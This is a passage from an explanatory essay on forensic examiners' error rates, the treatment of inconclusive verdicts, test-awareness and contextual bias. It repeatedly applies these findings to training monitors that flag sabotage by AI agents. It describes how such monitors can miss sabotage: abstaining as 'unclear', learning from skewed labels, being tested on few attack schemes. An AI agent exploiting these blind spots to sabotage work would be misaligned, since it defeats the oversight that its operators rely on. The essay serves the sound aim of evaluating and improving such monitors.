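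Ulery and colleagues attribute this imbalance partly to a culture among examiners that treats a false match as the worse mistake. That makes sense in a criminal court, where a false match can convict an innocent person. But a monitor that copies experts also copies how much evidence they require before accusing someone. If security reviewers are as reluctant to accuse an agent as fingerprint examiners are to accuse a suspect, a monitor trained on their verdicts will raise few false alarms and miss a good deal of sabotage. The company might have preferred more false alarms and less missed sabotage.

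The 0.1% figure is also easy to misread. The National Institute of Justice says it means examiners are wrong once in every 1,000 times they declare a match, and that the 7.5% figure means they are wrong in nearly 8 of every 100 exclusions. But the published rates are shares of the pairs, not of the verdicts. In this study, about 0.2% of declared matches and 11% of exclusions were wrong.

### Fingerprints in 2025

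By 2021 the FBI's database had grown to about 128 million people, and its search software had improved. According to the draft instructions for the follow-up, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, this might be a problem because a search of 1.28 billion fingers is more likely to find the right one but also more likely to turn up a stranger's print that looks very similar to the latent print. A human examiner then has to tell them apart.

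Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues therefore tested 156 examiners on pairs of prints that came from searches of the new system (*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, 2025). Each examiner received 80 pairs from different fingers and 20 from the same finger, without being told the proportion. The examiners gave 14,224 responses. To and Cuellar count 11,394 on different-finger pairs and 2,830 on same-finger pairs (*Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, 2026).

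| Response | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print unusable | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Examiners identified 62.6% of true matches (sensitivity) and excluded 69.8% of non-matches (specificity). Both figures look low because every inconclusive or unusable print lowers them. When examiners reached a definite conclusion, they were right on about 94% of same-finger pairs and 99.7% of different-finger pairs.

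Some legal writing gives the false positive rate as 0.29% instead of 0.2%, probably because it uses a different denominator. The 0.2% is a share of all 11,394 responses, including those where the examiner judged a print unusable and made no comparison. Excluding those leaves about 9,430 comparisons. About 27 false matches would be 0.24% of the responses, which rounds to 0.2%, and 0.29% of the comparisons.

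The 2011 figure leaves out unusable prints, so the fair comparison is between 0.15% then and 0.29% now. The rate nearly doubled, but one participant made most of the newer study's false matches. If there were about 27 in total, this person made at least 14, an error rate of more than one in six on the usual 80 different-finger pairs. The other 155 examiners together would have made at most 13, or about 0.1% of their responses, which matches the 2011 rate calculated the same way. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database had increased false matches.

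The miss rate, as a share of all responses to same-finger pairs, was 5.3% in the 2011 study and 4.2% in the newer one. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that examiners have improved, because the two studies used different prints and the first included many poor ones.

Two large tests of fingerprint examiners found that they rarely declare a false match. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) reports that they also do much better than laypeople, especially when two prints look alike but come from different people. Such pairs are still hard for experts, and the review cites work that found error rates of 15.9% and 18.1% under other conditions and with other materials.

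Quigley-McBride and Blackall also point out that the low error rates describe the examiners who took the tests and can't be credited to a method. Most examiners follow a sequence called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation, verification), which gives the order of steps but doesn't specify how many features must agree before an examiner declares a match. Two examiners can both follow it and apply quite different standards. A company that wrote ACE-V into a monitor's instructions would give it the steps without the trained judgement needed to apply them, and couldn't claim an error rate of 0.1% for the result. A monitor trained on the examiners' verdicts would have a better chance of matching their accuracy, but it would still need its own test.

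### Firearms and other disciplines

Firearms examiners judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge case by comparing microscopic marks. The FBI and the Ames Laboratory tested examiners in a study known as FBI-Ames. *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* (Monson, Smith and Bajic, 2022) describes how the researchers made the comparisons difficult. They used guns with parts made one after another on the production line, because such parts leave the most similar marks, and steel ammunition, which takes marks less readily than brass. All the items in a comparison came from guns of the same make and model, so examiners could not exclude a gun on general features such as calibre. Each comparison consisted of one questioned item and two reference items from a single gun, and the questioned item came from that gun about a third of the time.

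*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports the results of 8,640 comparisons by 173 examiners, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. The table leaves out items that examiners judged unsuitable and verdicts they didn't record properly.

| | Match | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, same gun | 76.6% | 20.5% | 2.9% |
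| Bullets, different guns | 0.7% | 65.5% | 33.8% |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 74.4% | 23.9% | 1.8% |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 0.9% | 50.6% | 48.5% |

After allowing for differences between examiners, Monson and colleagues estimate false positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, with upper limits of about 1.4% and 1.6%. They estimate miss rates of 2.87% for bullets and 1.87% for cartridge cases. The false positive rates are several times higher than those for fingerprints but still low for such difficult material.

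The large middle column is harder to interpret. When the bullets came from different guns, examiners called the comparison inconclusive about two times in three. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) sets out the dispute among statisticians over how to count these verdicts and over other features of the design. Engineers building a monitor must also decide how to treat inconclusive cases. If they drop these cases from the training data because they carry no clear label, the monitor learns only from the cases that experts found easy enough to decide, although in use it will have to judge the others as well.

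As in the newer fingerprint study, a few people made most of the errors. Ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 false matches between bullets. If all the examiners had been equally prone to error, about 19 of them would have made at least one false match. The examiner with the highest false-match rate declared a match on 4 of 18 sets of bullets from different guns. Neither years of experience nor type of training predicted who would make errors.

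Results are worse in some other disciplines. Palm prints seem to be harder than fingerprints. In 12,279 decisions on palm prints of known origin, 226 examiners had a false positive rate of 0.7% and a miss rate of 9.5%. The first published measurement for tyre tracks came from a test of 238 comparisons taken by 17 examiners and trainees. They gave a definite answer in only about 50 comparisons, roughly a fifth, and four of those answers were wrong. The sample is too small to give a precise error rate, but the result suggests that the accuracy of fingerprint examiners is no evidence for the accuracy of experts in a neighbouring field, let alone security reviewers.

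### Which mistakes come back

To learn whether the few errors examiners make are noise, researchers have to show the same cases to the same examiners again and to other examiners. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 of the examiners from the 2011 study after about seven months. Each received 25 pairs they had already judged, including up to five they had missed. Nobody told them they had seen the prints before or how they had done the first time.

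Examiners repeated about nine in ten of their matches and exclusions, and most of the changes were to inconclusive. Their errors were much less stable:

| | Same examiner, months later | A different examiner |
|---|---|---|
| False matches repeated | 0 of 4 | None of the 6 |
| Misses repeated | 30% (68 of 226) | 19% (estimate) |

Four retests are very few. Even if each false match had a 50% chance of recurring, there would be a one in sixteen chance that none of the four did. The evidence from other examiners is much stronger. In the original study, other examiners compared the same six pairs 143 times and never declared a match. On five of the pairs, a large majority correctly excluded a match, and on the sixth, most decisions were inconclusive. A second examiner who didn't know the first one's verdict would therefore have contradicted every false match. No two examiners made the same false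 match in the 2025 study either, even though its pairs came from a much larger database.

Misses are only partly random. Examiners wrongly excluded 6.3% of the same-finger pairs they received, so if misses were entirely random, an examiner who saw a missed pair again would miss it about 6% of the time. Examiners actually missed it again 30% of the time, nearly five times as often. A different examiner would miss the same pair an estimated 19% of the time, about three times the random rate. In 2025, other examiners reproduced a similar share of wrong exclusions, 15%.

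Some pairs were hard for almost everyone. In one, the exemplar was badly distorted, and 15 of the 18 examiners who compared it with the latent excluded it. In another, the finger had probably twisted as it touched the surface, changing the apparent flow of the ridges. Of 29 examiners, 13 excluded it and none declared a match. But such pairs don't account for all the repeated misses. Ulery and colleagues found that these misses weren't highly concentrated on particular pairs, and that some examiners excluded true matches much more readily than others did. This is probably why examiners were more likely to repeat their own misses than to make the same misses as someone else.

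### What a copy would keep

A monitor trained on the verdicts of many fingerprint examiners would probably make fewer false matches than they do. For each of the six false matches in the 2011 study, it would have learned from one examiner who declared a match and more than 20 who didn't. This case favours copying experts, because averaging their verdicts removes random errors.

A monitor trained on a single examiner who declares a false match on one pair in six would learn to do the same, because errors that frequent are a habit rather than occasional slips. A company could not avoid such an examiner by checking credentials, since three of the five examiners who made false matches in 2011 were certified, in line with the proportion among all participants. It could instead have several reviewers judge the same transcripts and look for one who repeatedly disagrees with the rest. That doesn't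 require ground truth, but it won't show whether that reviewer is careless or is the only one who sees the problem.

When nearly all experts make the same mistake, disagreement among them won't reveal it. A monitor that had learned the most common verdict on the distorted exemplar would exclude the true match every time. The researchers could spot that mistake only because they knew whose finger had made both prints.

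Among the retested examiners, the miss rate was 8.8%. Ulery and colleagues estimate that 1.7% of true matches would have been wrongly excluded twice if a different examiner had checked every exclusion without knowing the first verdict, and 2.7% if the same examiners had checked their own exclusions months later. A monitor trained on one reviewer's verdicts and then used to check her work is closer to an examiner rechecking her own work, and may be worse because its verdicts vary less than hers. A company that wants a second opinion would do better to train the monitor on a different reviewer's verdicts.

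Examiners who don't repeat a miss don't necessarily reach the right answer. When examiners saw 226 of their missed comparisons again, they did not repeat the miss in 158, but they correctly reported a match in only 47 of those. They called 97 inconclusive and judged the latent print unusable in the other 14. Much of what looks like random error in the misses therefore comes from examiners who are unsure whether to answer "no" or "can't tell". A monitor that can only flag or pass a transcript has to resolve that uncertainty one way or the other. If its builders let every doubtful transcript pass, most of the misses that the experts would have taken back will stay misses.

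## Why do some statisticians say the real error rates are still unknown?

The FBI's firearms study counted every inconclusive verdict as correct when calculating its low false positive rates. Some statisticians object to this, as well as to how researchers recruit examiners and treat unanswered questions, and to the fact that examiners know they are taking a test.

### When half the answers are "inconclusive"

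Suppose examiners compare 100 pairs of bullets from different guns. They declare one match, exclude 49 pairs and call 50 inconclusive. Their false positive rate depends on how the researchers count the 50 inconclusive results.

| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | 1 / 100 | 1% |
| Drop | 1 / 50 | 2% |
| Count as half an error | 26 / 100 | 26% |
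| Count as errors | 51 / 100 | 51% |

*A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) describes all four methods and notes that the best-known fingerprint and firearms studies used the top one, which gives the lowest rate. The invented numbers are close to the real ones. For the FBI study's cartridge cases, *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues) calculates a false positive rate of 0.92% or 51.4%, depending on the method. It recommends publishing both extremes, as the US Food and Drug Administration advises for medical tests with unclear results.

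Those who count inconclusive answers as errors argue that an examiner could otherwise get a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" on every hard comparison. Cuellar told the science magazine Undark, for its 2026 report *Rifling Through the Evidence*, that a student who answered "inconclusive" in an exam would get no credit. The usual reply is that some bullets are too damaged to compare, and an examiner who admits this has done her job. But the examiners' professional association accepts that an inconclusive answer can be inappropriate. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* criticizes the association's report for never explaining how to tell when an inconclusive answer is inappropriate, even though nearly half the answers on one commercial firearms test were inconclusive.

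Dropping the inconclusives can give absurd results. Some laboratories, including the FBI's, forbid examiners to exclude a match on the basis of fine marks unless they have the gun. Luby and Kadane looked separately at the examiners in the bullet study who never made such an exclusion. Whenever these examiners gave a definite answer about bullets from different guns, they wrongly declared a match. Dropping their inconclusives therefore gives a false positive rate of 100%, while counting them as correct gives 0.4%.

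Rules like this also mean that an inconclusive doesn't always show that the examiner was in doubt. In the bullet study, examiners failed to give a definite answer about three times as often when the bullets came from different guns as when they came from the same gun. Smith and Wells found a larger imbalance in other firearms data, with inconclusives on 32% of true mismatches and 1% of true matches. They conclude, in Iowa State University's *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method*, that the examiners "almost certainly knew" that most of these cases were mismatches. This matters to an innocent suspect, who needs an exclusion but gets an inconclusive. Luby and Kadane cite work suggesting that prosecutors sometimes present an inconclusive as evidence of guilt, although in these data it makes a mismatch more likely.

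### Splitting the inconclusives

Luby and Kadane propose to divide the inconclusives between the examiners and the test items. Imagine that eight examiners judge four items and that a quarter of their answers are inconclusive. If two examiners call everything inconclusive and the other six never do, the examiners are responsible. If all eight call the same item inconclusive and decide the other three, the item is responsible. Real data fall in between, so Luby and Kadane estimate how much examiners differ in their tendency to answer "inconclusive" and how much items differ in their tendency to get that answer:

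$$r = \frac{\text{variance between examiners}}{\text{variance between examiners} + \text{variance between items}}$$

They then count a fraction $r$ of the inconclusives against the examiners:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{errors} + r \times \text{inconclusives}}{\text{all comparisons}}$$

Different examiners saw different items, so the variances are estimated with a model from standardised testing that gives each examiner and each item its own score. The figures for bullets below cover only examiners who made at least one exclusion based on fine marks.

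| | Error rate, inconclusives correct | $r$ | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, different fingers | 0.1% | 20% | 4.2% |
| Fingerprints, same finger | 7.5% | 7% | 10.6% |
| Bullets, different guns | 0.8% | 87% | 50.7% |
| Bullets, same gun | 3.6% | 37% | 11.6% |

The 50.7% is less damning than it looks, because $r$ depends on the researchers' choice of items as well as on the examiners. The fingerprint study mixed very clear prints with very poor ones. The bullet study used a few types of gun and one brand of ammunition, so its items were more alike, and the formula therefore attributes more of the inconclusives to the examiners. If the bullets had varied as much as the fingerprints and nothing else had changed, $r$ would have been about 36% and the failure rate about 21%, which is still far above 0.8%.

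In *'Inconclusives'*, a published commentary, Biedermann (2026) welcomes the analysis but doubts that any inconclusive can be an error. He argues that an error is a mismatch between an examiner's statement and the truth, and that "inconclusive" makes no statement to compare. To call it a mistake, someone has to decide that the examiner ought to have answered, which is a value judgement. Biedermann suspects that the "failure rate" implicitly reintroduces the idea of an erroneous inconclusive, and asks how a court should use an error rate and a failure rate together. He also thinks a single rate for a whole discipline makes its poor examiners look better than they are and its good ones look worse. That criticism fits the bullet study well, since a small minority of its examiners made all the false matches. Biedermann would rather know how often a particular examiner gives a definite answer,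 and he would eventually replace the three verdicts with a continuous measure of the strength of the evidence.

### Who takes the test, and who finishes it

Even when a study counts answers properly, its error rate can mislead if the participants don't represent the examiners who testify in court. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, report that every black-box study they know of relied on volunteers. The FBI's firearms study also accepted only qualified, practising examiners who belonged to the professional association and worked in an accredited public laboratory in the United States. Courts don't require any of this, and in some cases two days of formal training has been enough for a witness to testify as an expert. Khan and Carriquiry checked the CVs of 60 firearms experts in a legal database and found that only 38.3% had both association membership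 and a public employer. These 60 experts aren't a representative sample either, because the database leans towards federal cases.

The FBI team acknowledges that it used a sample of convenience, but Monson and colleagues reply that there is "no empirical basis for an assumption of superior performance" among volunteers. Nobody has tested firearms volunteers against examiners who declined, so the assumption that volunteers are representative is also untested, and a study that presents its results as representative needs some evidence that they are. The little evidence available favours the critics. In the large palm print study, participants employed outside the United States were 18% of the active examiners and made half of the false matches. The firearms study excluded such examiners.

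Many volunteers also leave questions unanswered. In the palm print study, 328 people enrolled, but only 185 gave a verdict on any pair from different palms. Those 185 completed 2,560 (63%) of the 4,070 such comparisons the researchers had assigned them. If people skip questions at random, the measured error rate is only less precise, but if they skip the ones they would have got wrong, it is too low.

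Khan and Carriquiry found some signs of the second pattern. Examiners outside the United States and those from unaccredited laboratories made more errors and also skipped more items. Examiners outside the United States made up 29% of those who skipped more than half of their items, compared with 19% of all those analysed. But two other groups with higher error rates did not skip more, and Khan and Carriquiry describe the evidence as weak. They couldn't check whether the skipped items were harder, because the palm print researchers declined to release them.

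To show how much missing answers could matter, Khan and Carriquiry simulated a bullet study with 173 examiners. They made ten examiners wrong on more than half of the different-gun comparisons, made the others almost always right, and deleted about 18% of the answers. When each wrong answer had an 87% chance of being deleted, the false positive rate fell from 3.6% to 0.7%, the same rate as in the FBI study.

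The simulation proves only that a study could report an error rate of 0.7% when the true rate was five times higher. The FBI later released some of its data, which don't fit the simulation. Every examiner who made a false match had answered all the assigned questions, and the other examiners had answered either all or half. This looks more like running out of time than avoiding hard questions, and Monson and colleagues say that some volunteers withdrew because of their workload. But busy examiners may differ from those who finish, and the FBI has not published which questions went unanswered.

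### The verdict on 28 firearms studies

Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 black-box studies of firearms examiners and concluded that none of them could establish that the method is valid. They object to the unrepresentative samples, the missing answers and the way inconclusive answers were treated. They also object that no study calculated in advance how many guns and examiners it needed, and that none measured its uncertainty properly.

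The statisticians also object that the reported confidence interval is too narrow because it ignores differences between guns. The FBI study reported a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.6% for the error rate on cartridge cases. The interval is narrow because examiners made thousands of comparisons, but all the cartridge cases came from 37 guns, which make only 18 separate pairs. If 18% of all pairs of guns left marks so alike that they fooled every examiner, 18 pairs chosen at random would still include no such pairs about 3% of the time. Recruiting more examiners would not help, because they would be looking at the same guns. When Cuellar and colleagues allow for differences between guns, their interval extends to at least 18%.

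That figure is the limit of what the data can rule out, not an estimate of the real rate. Still, guns do differ a great deal. In the FBI study, examiners excluded between 26% and 86% of different-gun cartridge comparisons, depending on which of 27 pistols of the same model was involved. In a deliberately difficult Dutch-led study, 77 examiners compared images of cartridge cases from 22 pairs of Glock pistols. For one pair, 60% of the definite verdicts were false matches and the rest were correct exclusions.

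Practitioners read the same studies more favourably. Nichols Forensic Science Consulting's *Report of Findings RISCL* (2024) argues that the low error rates in these studies show that trained examiners can reliably tell whether marks share a source, while accepting that errors happen. The FBI study supports part of this argument. Its examiners declared a match far more often when the bullets really came from the same gun, and no way of counting inconclusives removes that gap, so they plainly have some skill. But the studies can't provide a trustworthy estimate of how often examiners make mistakes in casework. Carriquiry similarly insists in Undark that firearms examination is not junk science, but also says that "we don't know error rates."

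Cuellar's later project, *Data Simulation for Firearms Validity Studies*, separates the flaws that damage a study's data from those that only affect the summary. Researchers with the raw answers can recount the inconclusives, widen the intervals and sometimes adjust for missing answers, but they can't recover what the study would have found with more guns, different examiners or more realistic conditions. Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026) respond to the review in *Towards cumulative forensic science* by proposing research practices that would let later studies build on one another.

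### The tests in Houston

The examiners in these studies all knew they were being tested, which could bias the results in either direction. Luby and Kadane point out that examiners who want their field to look good may answer "inconclusive" more often than they would at work. Examiners may also take more risks, because a wrong answer on a test can't send anyone to prison. Researchers can measure the effect with blind proficiency tests, in which examiners get cases with known answers as part of their ordinary work, without being told.

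The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind testing in its firearms section in December 2015. According to *Blind Testing in Firearms Examination*, from the US forensic statistics research centre CSAFE, the section's managers create mock cases and submit them as routine casework. The examiners know that mock cases exist but not which cases they are. Peter Stout, who runs the laboratory, gives a gift card to anyone who spots one and charges a dollar to anyone who mistakes a real case for a mock one. One examiner recognised a mock case because the gun smelled too old for a recent crime.

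*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 570 determinations from 51 mock cases, none of them unsatisfactory. However, when the true answer was a match or a non-match, examiners answered "inconclusive" 40.3% of the time, so the laboratory must have accepted inconclusives as satisfactory. The sample is also small. If the cases were independent, finding no mistakes in 51 cases would still be compatible with mistakes in up to about 6% of cases.

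Examiners recognised some of the programme's mock cases as tests, which allowed an unplanned comparison. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (Scurich, Albright and colleagues, 2025) compares those cases with the ones examiners took for real. (The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour when they know someone is studying them.) Undark reports that three of the 11 examiners recognised tests, and that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they recognised one. Similarly, examiners in a 2022 survey by Scurich and colleagues put their inconclusive rate in casework at about 20%, whereas the rate has exceeded 50% in studies where examiners knew they were being tested.

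If examiners call fewer comparisons inconclusive in casework than in studies, the published false positive rates are probably too low for casework. Examiners will declare matches or exclusions in some comparisons they would have called inconclusive in a study, and some of those conclusions will be wrong.

But the study didn't randomly assign which examiners would know about which tests. The examiners who spotted tests may be suspicious by temperament, and suspicious people may answer "inconclusive" more often anyway. With only three such examiners, there is no good way to tell whether temperament or knowing about the test explains their answers. Knowing about the test also can't explain the whole difference from casework, since the Houston examiners' inconclusive rate on mock cases was about twice the surveyed casework rate of 20%, even though they believed most of the mock cases were real.

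The study is now in dispute. The psychologist Max Guyll told Undark that several issues prevent firm conclusions from the data, but he would not give details on the record. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist whose testimony the study quotes, objected that it left out important context and that comparing national studies with one laboratory's tests is "comparing apples to oranges." The journal's editor confirmed that it had opened an investigation after people raised concerns. Scurich thinks the criticisms have little substance. The cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror argued in a letter to the journal, *Black-box studies do not reflect decisions and errors in casework* (2025), that the Houston data refute black-box studies as conducted so far. Stout, a co-author of the disputed study, sees a difference between tests that examiners spotted and tests they didn't, but warns that a handful of examiners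 in one laboratory may not represent the roughly 900 in the country.

The Houston result seems too fragile to support Dror's conclusion, but it is a good reason to run the same comparison on purpose, with more examiners and a random choice of which tests to declare.

### Training a monitor on the same examiners

A company that trained a monitor on these examiners, or on security reviewers with similar habits, would face each of these problems in a different form.

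Inconclusive answers are the easiest to exploit. Suppose the company lets its monitor answer "unclear" and tests it on 100 transcripts that contain sabotage. The monitor flags 40, passes 2 and marks 58 as unclear. If "unclear" counts as correct, the miss rate is 2%. But if an agent's work goes ahead unless the monitor flags it, 60 of the 100 acts of sabotage succeed. A monitor can learn to answer "unclear" from experts who abstain on hard cases. A company that compares monitors only by their definite verdicts will tend to pick the ones that abstain most.

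The company can at least settle the question that divides Biedermann from Luby and Kadane, because it decides what happens to an unclear transcript and can score the answer "unclear" by that consequence. If unclear transcripts go to human reviewers, the score should include the reviewers' errors and time. There may also be far more transcripts than they can read.

Training labels also don't always show why an expert abstained. Some firearms examiners answer "inconclusive" because they can't tell, and others because their laboratory forbids them from ruling out a match. A model trained on both groups' answers would learn a mix of the examiners' judgments and their laboratories' rules. The company should ask its reviewers to record what they believe separately from what they are willing to report.

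Relying on volunteers does less harm to the monitor itself than to the accuracy of claims about it. If the most eager reviewers are also the best, a monitor that copies them may be excellent. But it would be a mistake to measure only the eager reviewers' error rate, train the monitor on every reviewer's labels, and assume the measured rate still applies.

Skipped cases do more damage because they can be missing from both the training data and the test data. If reviewers avoid long, confusing transcripts, the monitor is trained and tested on few of them, so its score doesn't reflect its weakness on them. The company needs to keep a record of every transcript it assigned, including the ones nobody finished.

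Synthetic attacks have a problem much like that of too few guns. A company might generate 10,000 sabotage transcripts from 20 basic schemes and find that its monitor catches all of them. For estimating how many kinds of sabotage the monitor misses, the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 10,000. Even if the 20 schemes were a random sample of possible schemes, the monitor could still be missing up to about 14% of them.

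If test-awareness affects reviewers as Scurich and colleagues believe, the source of the labels matters. Reviewers in a special labelling exercise know that someone will check their answers, and may mark more transcripts as unclear than they would on an ordinary day. A monitor trained on those labels would copy how reviewers behave when tested. Labels from ordinary work avoid this, but ordinary work rarely comes with correct answers. To learn how good those labels are, the company would have to slip in cases with known answers, as Houston does.

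## How does irrelevant information change an expert's conclusion?

Labels from ordinary work have another drawback, because experts at work know things about a case that they would never be told in a test. Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025) reports that fingerprint examiners learn about the suspect's criminal history over 40% of the time. A criminal record has no bearing on whether two prints look alike, but it may make an examiner more willing to declare a match. Psychologists call it contextual bias when information like this changes a verdict.

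### A confession and a curved surface

The US National Commission on Forensic Science distinguished task-relevant from task-irrelevant information in 2015, and Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, writes the distinction as a formula. Let $E$ be everything the examiner observes in the two prints. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the same finger made both, and $A$ the alternative that different fingers did. To judge how strongly the prints support a match, she needs two probabilities. One is $p(E \mid H)$, the chance of seeing prints like these if the same finger made them, and the other is $p(E \mid A)$, the chance of seeing them if different fingers did. A piece of contextual information, $CI$, is task-relevant if it changes at least one of them:

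$$p(E \mid H, CI) \neq p(E \mid H) \quad \text{or} \quad p(E \mid A, CI) \neq p(E \mid A)$$

If it changes neither, it is task-irrelevant.

Suppose the examiner learns that the crime-scene print came from a curved surface. Curved surfaces distort prints, so she should now expect some differences in shape even if the suspect left the print. That changes $p(E \mid H)$, so the information is relevant. Now suppose she learns that the suspect has confessed. His confession doesn't affect how similar the two prints should look if his finger made the crime-scene print, or how similar they should look if someone else's did, so neither probability changes.

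The confession is still evidence of guilt, and it raises the probability that $H$ is true. But the jury will hear about it separately and can weigh it themselves, so the examiner's job is to report only the evidence the prints add.

The same test works for a security reviewer. It is relevant that an agent's task was to change passwords, because she should then expect even a harmless transcript to contain passwords. The fact that a colleague flagged the same agent last week is irrelevant, because it doesn't change what a harmless or a harmful transcript would look like.

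### Experiments on working examiners

In 2006, Dror and Charlton gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the examiners had already judged in real cases, without telling them. Some pairs came with a story that the suspect had confessed, which suggests a match, or had a verified alibi, which suggests an exclusion. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier verdicts, as Stewart and Kukucka (2025) recount in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*.

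The famous 2006 experiment is weak evidence on its own that an irrelevant story changes fingerprint examiners' verdicts. Six examiners made 24 judgements with a story attached, and four of those verdicts (17%) changed. But examiners who were retested without any story also changed about one in ten of their matches and exclusions. At that rate, four or more of the 24 verdicts would change by chance about one time in five.

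The effect was much larger in another small experiment from the same year. Dror and colleagues gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had previously declared a match, and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Four of the five no longer declared a match. Chance is unlikely to explain that result, although few real cases include such an obvious hint.

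Even DNA analysis, which seems more objective, requires judgement when a sample mixes several people's DNA. Dror and Hampikian (2011) studied a mixture from a real rape case. The original analysts knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain and would testify against the others, and they concluded that they could not exclude another suspect from the mixture. Dror and Hampikian showed the same data to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. Twelve excluded that suspect, four said the data were inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original conclusion. However, the analysts weren't randomly assigned to know about the plea bargain. The original analysts worked in a different laboratory and may have followed different rules, which could explain part of the gap. The plea bargain also can't explain why the 17 disagreed with one another, since none of them knew about it.

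A 2012 study of fingerprint database searches is more convincing because it was randomised. The search software lists candidate prints with the most similar at the top, but Dror and colleagues shuffled the lists before examiners saw them. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cooper and Meterko's systematic review found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation bias. This count is good evidence that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. Journals may also be more willing to publish studies that find a bias than studies that find none.

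### Two experiments with faces

Recent experiments are larger, but their participants are not experts. Stewart and Kukucka tested 149 adults recruited online, after excluding seven who guessed the study's purpose. Participants saw a robber's face from a surveillance camera next to three candidates that face-recognition software had supposedly found. The researchers assigned the candidates' biographies at random: one had convictions for similar crimes, one was already in prison when the robbery happened, and one had served in the Coast Guard. None of the three was the robber. Of the 84 participants who picked somebody, 51% picked the man with the convictions, 26% the man in prison and 23% the man from the Coast Guard.

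The other results are less clear. Being in prison at the time is a perfect alibi, yet it did not protect that candidate. In a second task, the candidates had randomly assigned "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84 instead of biographies. Participants thought the high-scoring face looked more like the criminal, but they picked all three about equally often. Only 21 of the 149 participants met the researchers' planned standard on an attention check, but the researchers kept the others in. Stewart and Kukucka argue that inattention usually weakens an effect, so the true bias may be larger. Inattention could also explain why the alibi didn't help, if people noticed "incarcerated" but missed the date.

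Curley and colleagues had 195 people watch 36 short clips of someone walking down a corridor. After each clip, they saw a photograph and decided whether it showed the same person. Before some photographs, they read that a "super-recogniser", someone with an exceptional memory for faces, had said the person did or didn't match. The researchers made these statements up, and half were wrong.

| Share of correct answers | Told "match" | Told nothing | Told "no match" |
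|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 83.5% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
| Different person | 75.5% | 78.7% | 83.4% |

Averaged over all the photographs, the statements had no significant effect on accuracy, because the effects of right and wrong ones roughly cancelled out. But participants were about eight percentage points less accurate when the statement was wrong than when it was right. Their scores on a standard test of face memory didn't predict their accuracy. Only one participant scored like a super-recogniser, though, so the study can't show whether super-recognisers resist the influence of such statements.

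### Do the results apply to experts and ordinary cases?

Many of these studies rely on ambiguous material, which is a fair objection. Stewart and Kukucka themselves cite studies in which context influenced judgements of difficult fingerprints more than easy ones, and of distorted bitemarks more than pristine ones. An examiner with two clear prints is probably fairly safe from bias, but people most need an expert's judgement when the comparison is hard.

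There is little evidence that experts do better than amateurs on the internet, though it is also reasonable to doubt that the two groups behave alike. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that compared them directly. It found that misleading information had the same effect on experienced crime scene investigators as on undergraduates at a mock crime scene. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) describes an experiment in which psychiatrists and psychologists rated offenders' case files. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had. The effect was smaller with a highly standardised rating scale than with a looser one, so a strict checklist may offer some protection.

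Experience is unlikely to help much, because examiners rarely learn that context has misled them. DiCiro and Sreenivasan add that experts tend to see bias in their colleagues but not in themselves, and that willpower doesn't remove the bias.

### A lower bar for a match

Context could change how similar two prints look to an examiner, as it seems to have changed how similar the faces looked to Stewart and Kukucka's participants. It could also change only how much similarity she requires to call them a match. Thompson analyzes the second possibility.

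Thompson models each pair of prints as a point on a scale of perceived similarity. Pairs from the same finger usually score higher than pairs from different fingers, but the two ranges overlap. The examiner declares a match if the pair scores above one threshold, declares an exclusion if it scores below a lower one, and calls it inconclusive if it falls in between. He fitted this model to the 2011 fingerprint study and estimated that its examiners set their match threshold 2.97 standard deviations above the average for different-finger pairs.

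At that threshold, an examiner is about 500 times as likely to declare a match when the prints share a source as when they don't. If she lowers it by about a quarter of a standard deviation, the ratio falls to around 250. At a threshold of 2.0, it is only 39. The ratio falls quickly because she already identifies most true matches, so lowering the threshold adds relatively few, while false matches start near zero and increase by a much larger proportion.

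To see what this does to suspects, Thompson built a simple imaginary court. An eyewitness picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if the witness and the examiner both identify the suspect. If the witness identifies him and the examiner says "inconclusive", it convicts half the time, and otherwise it acquits. These are some of his results:

| Match threshold | Exclusion threshold | Guilty suspects convicted | Innocent suspects convicted |
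|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 1.25 | 62.4% | 1.6% |
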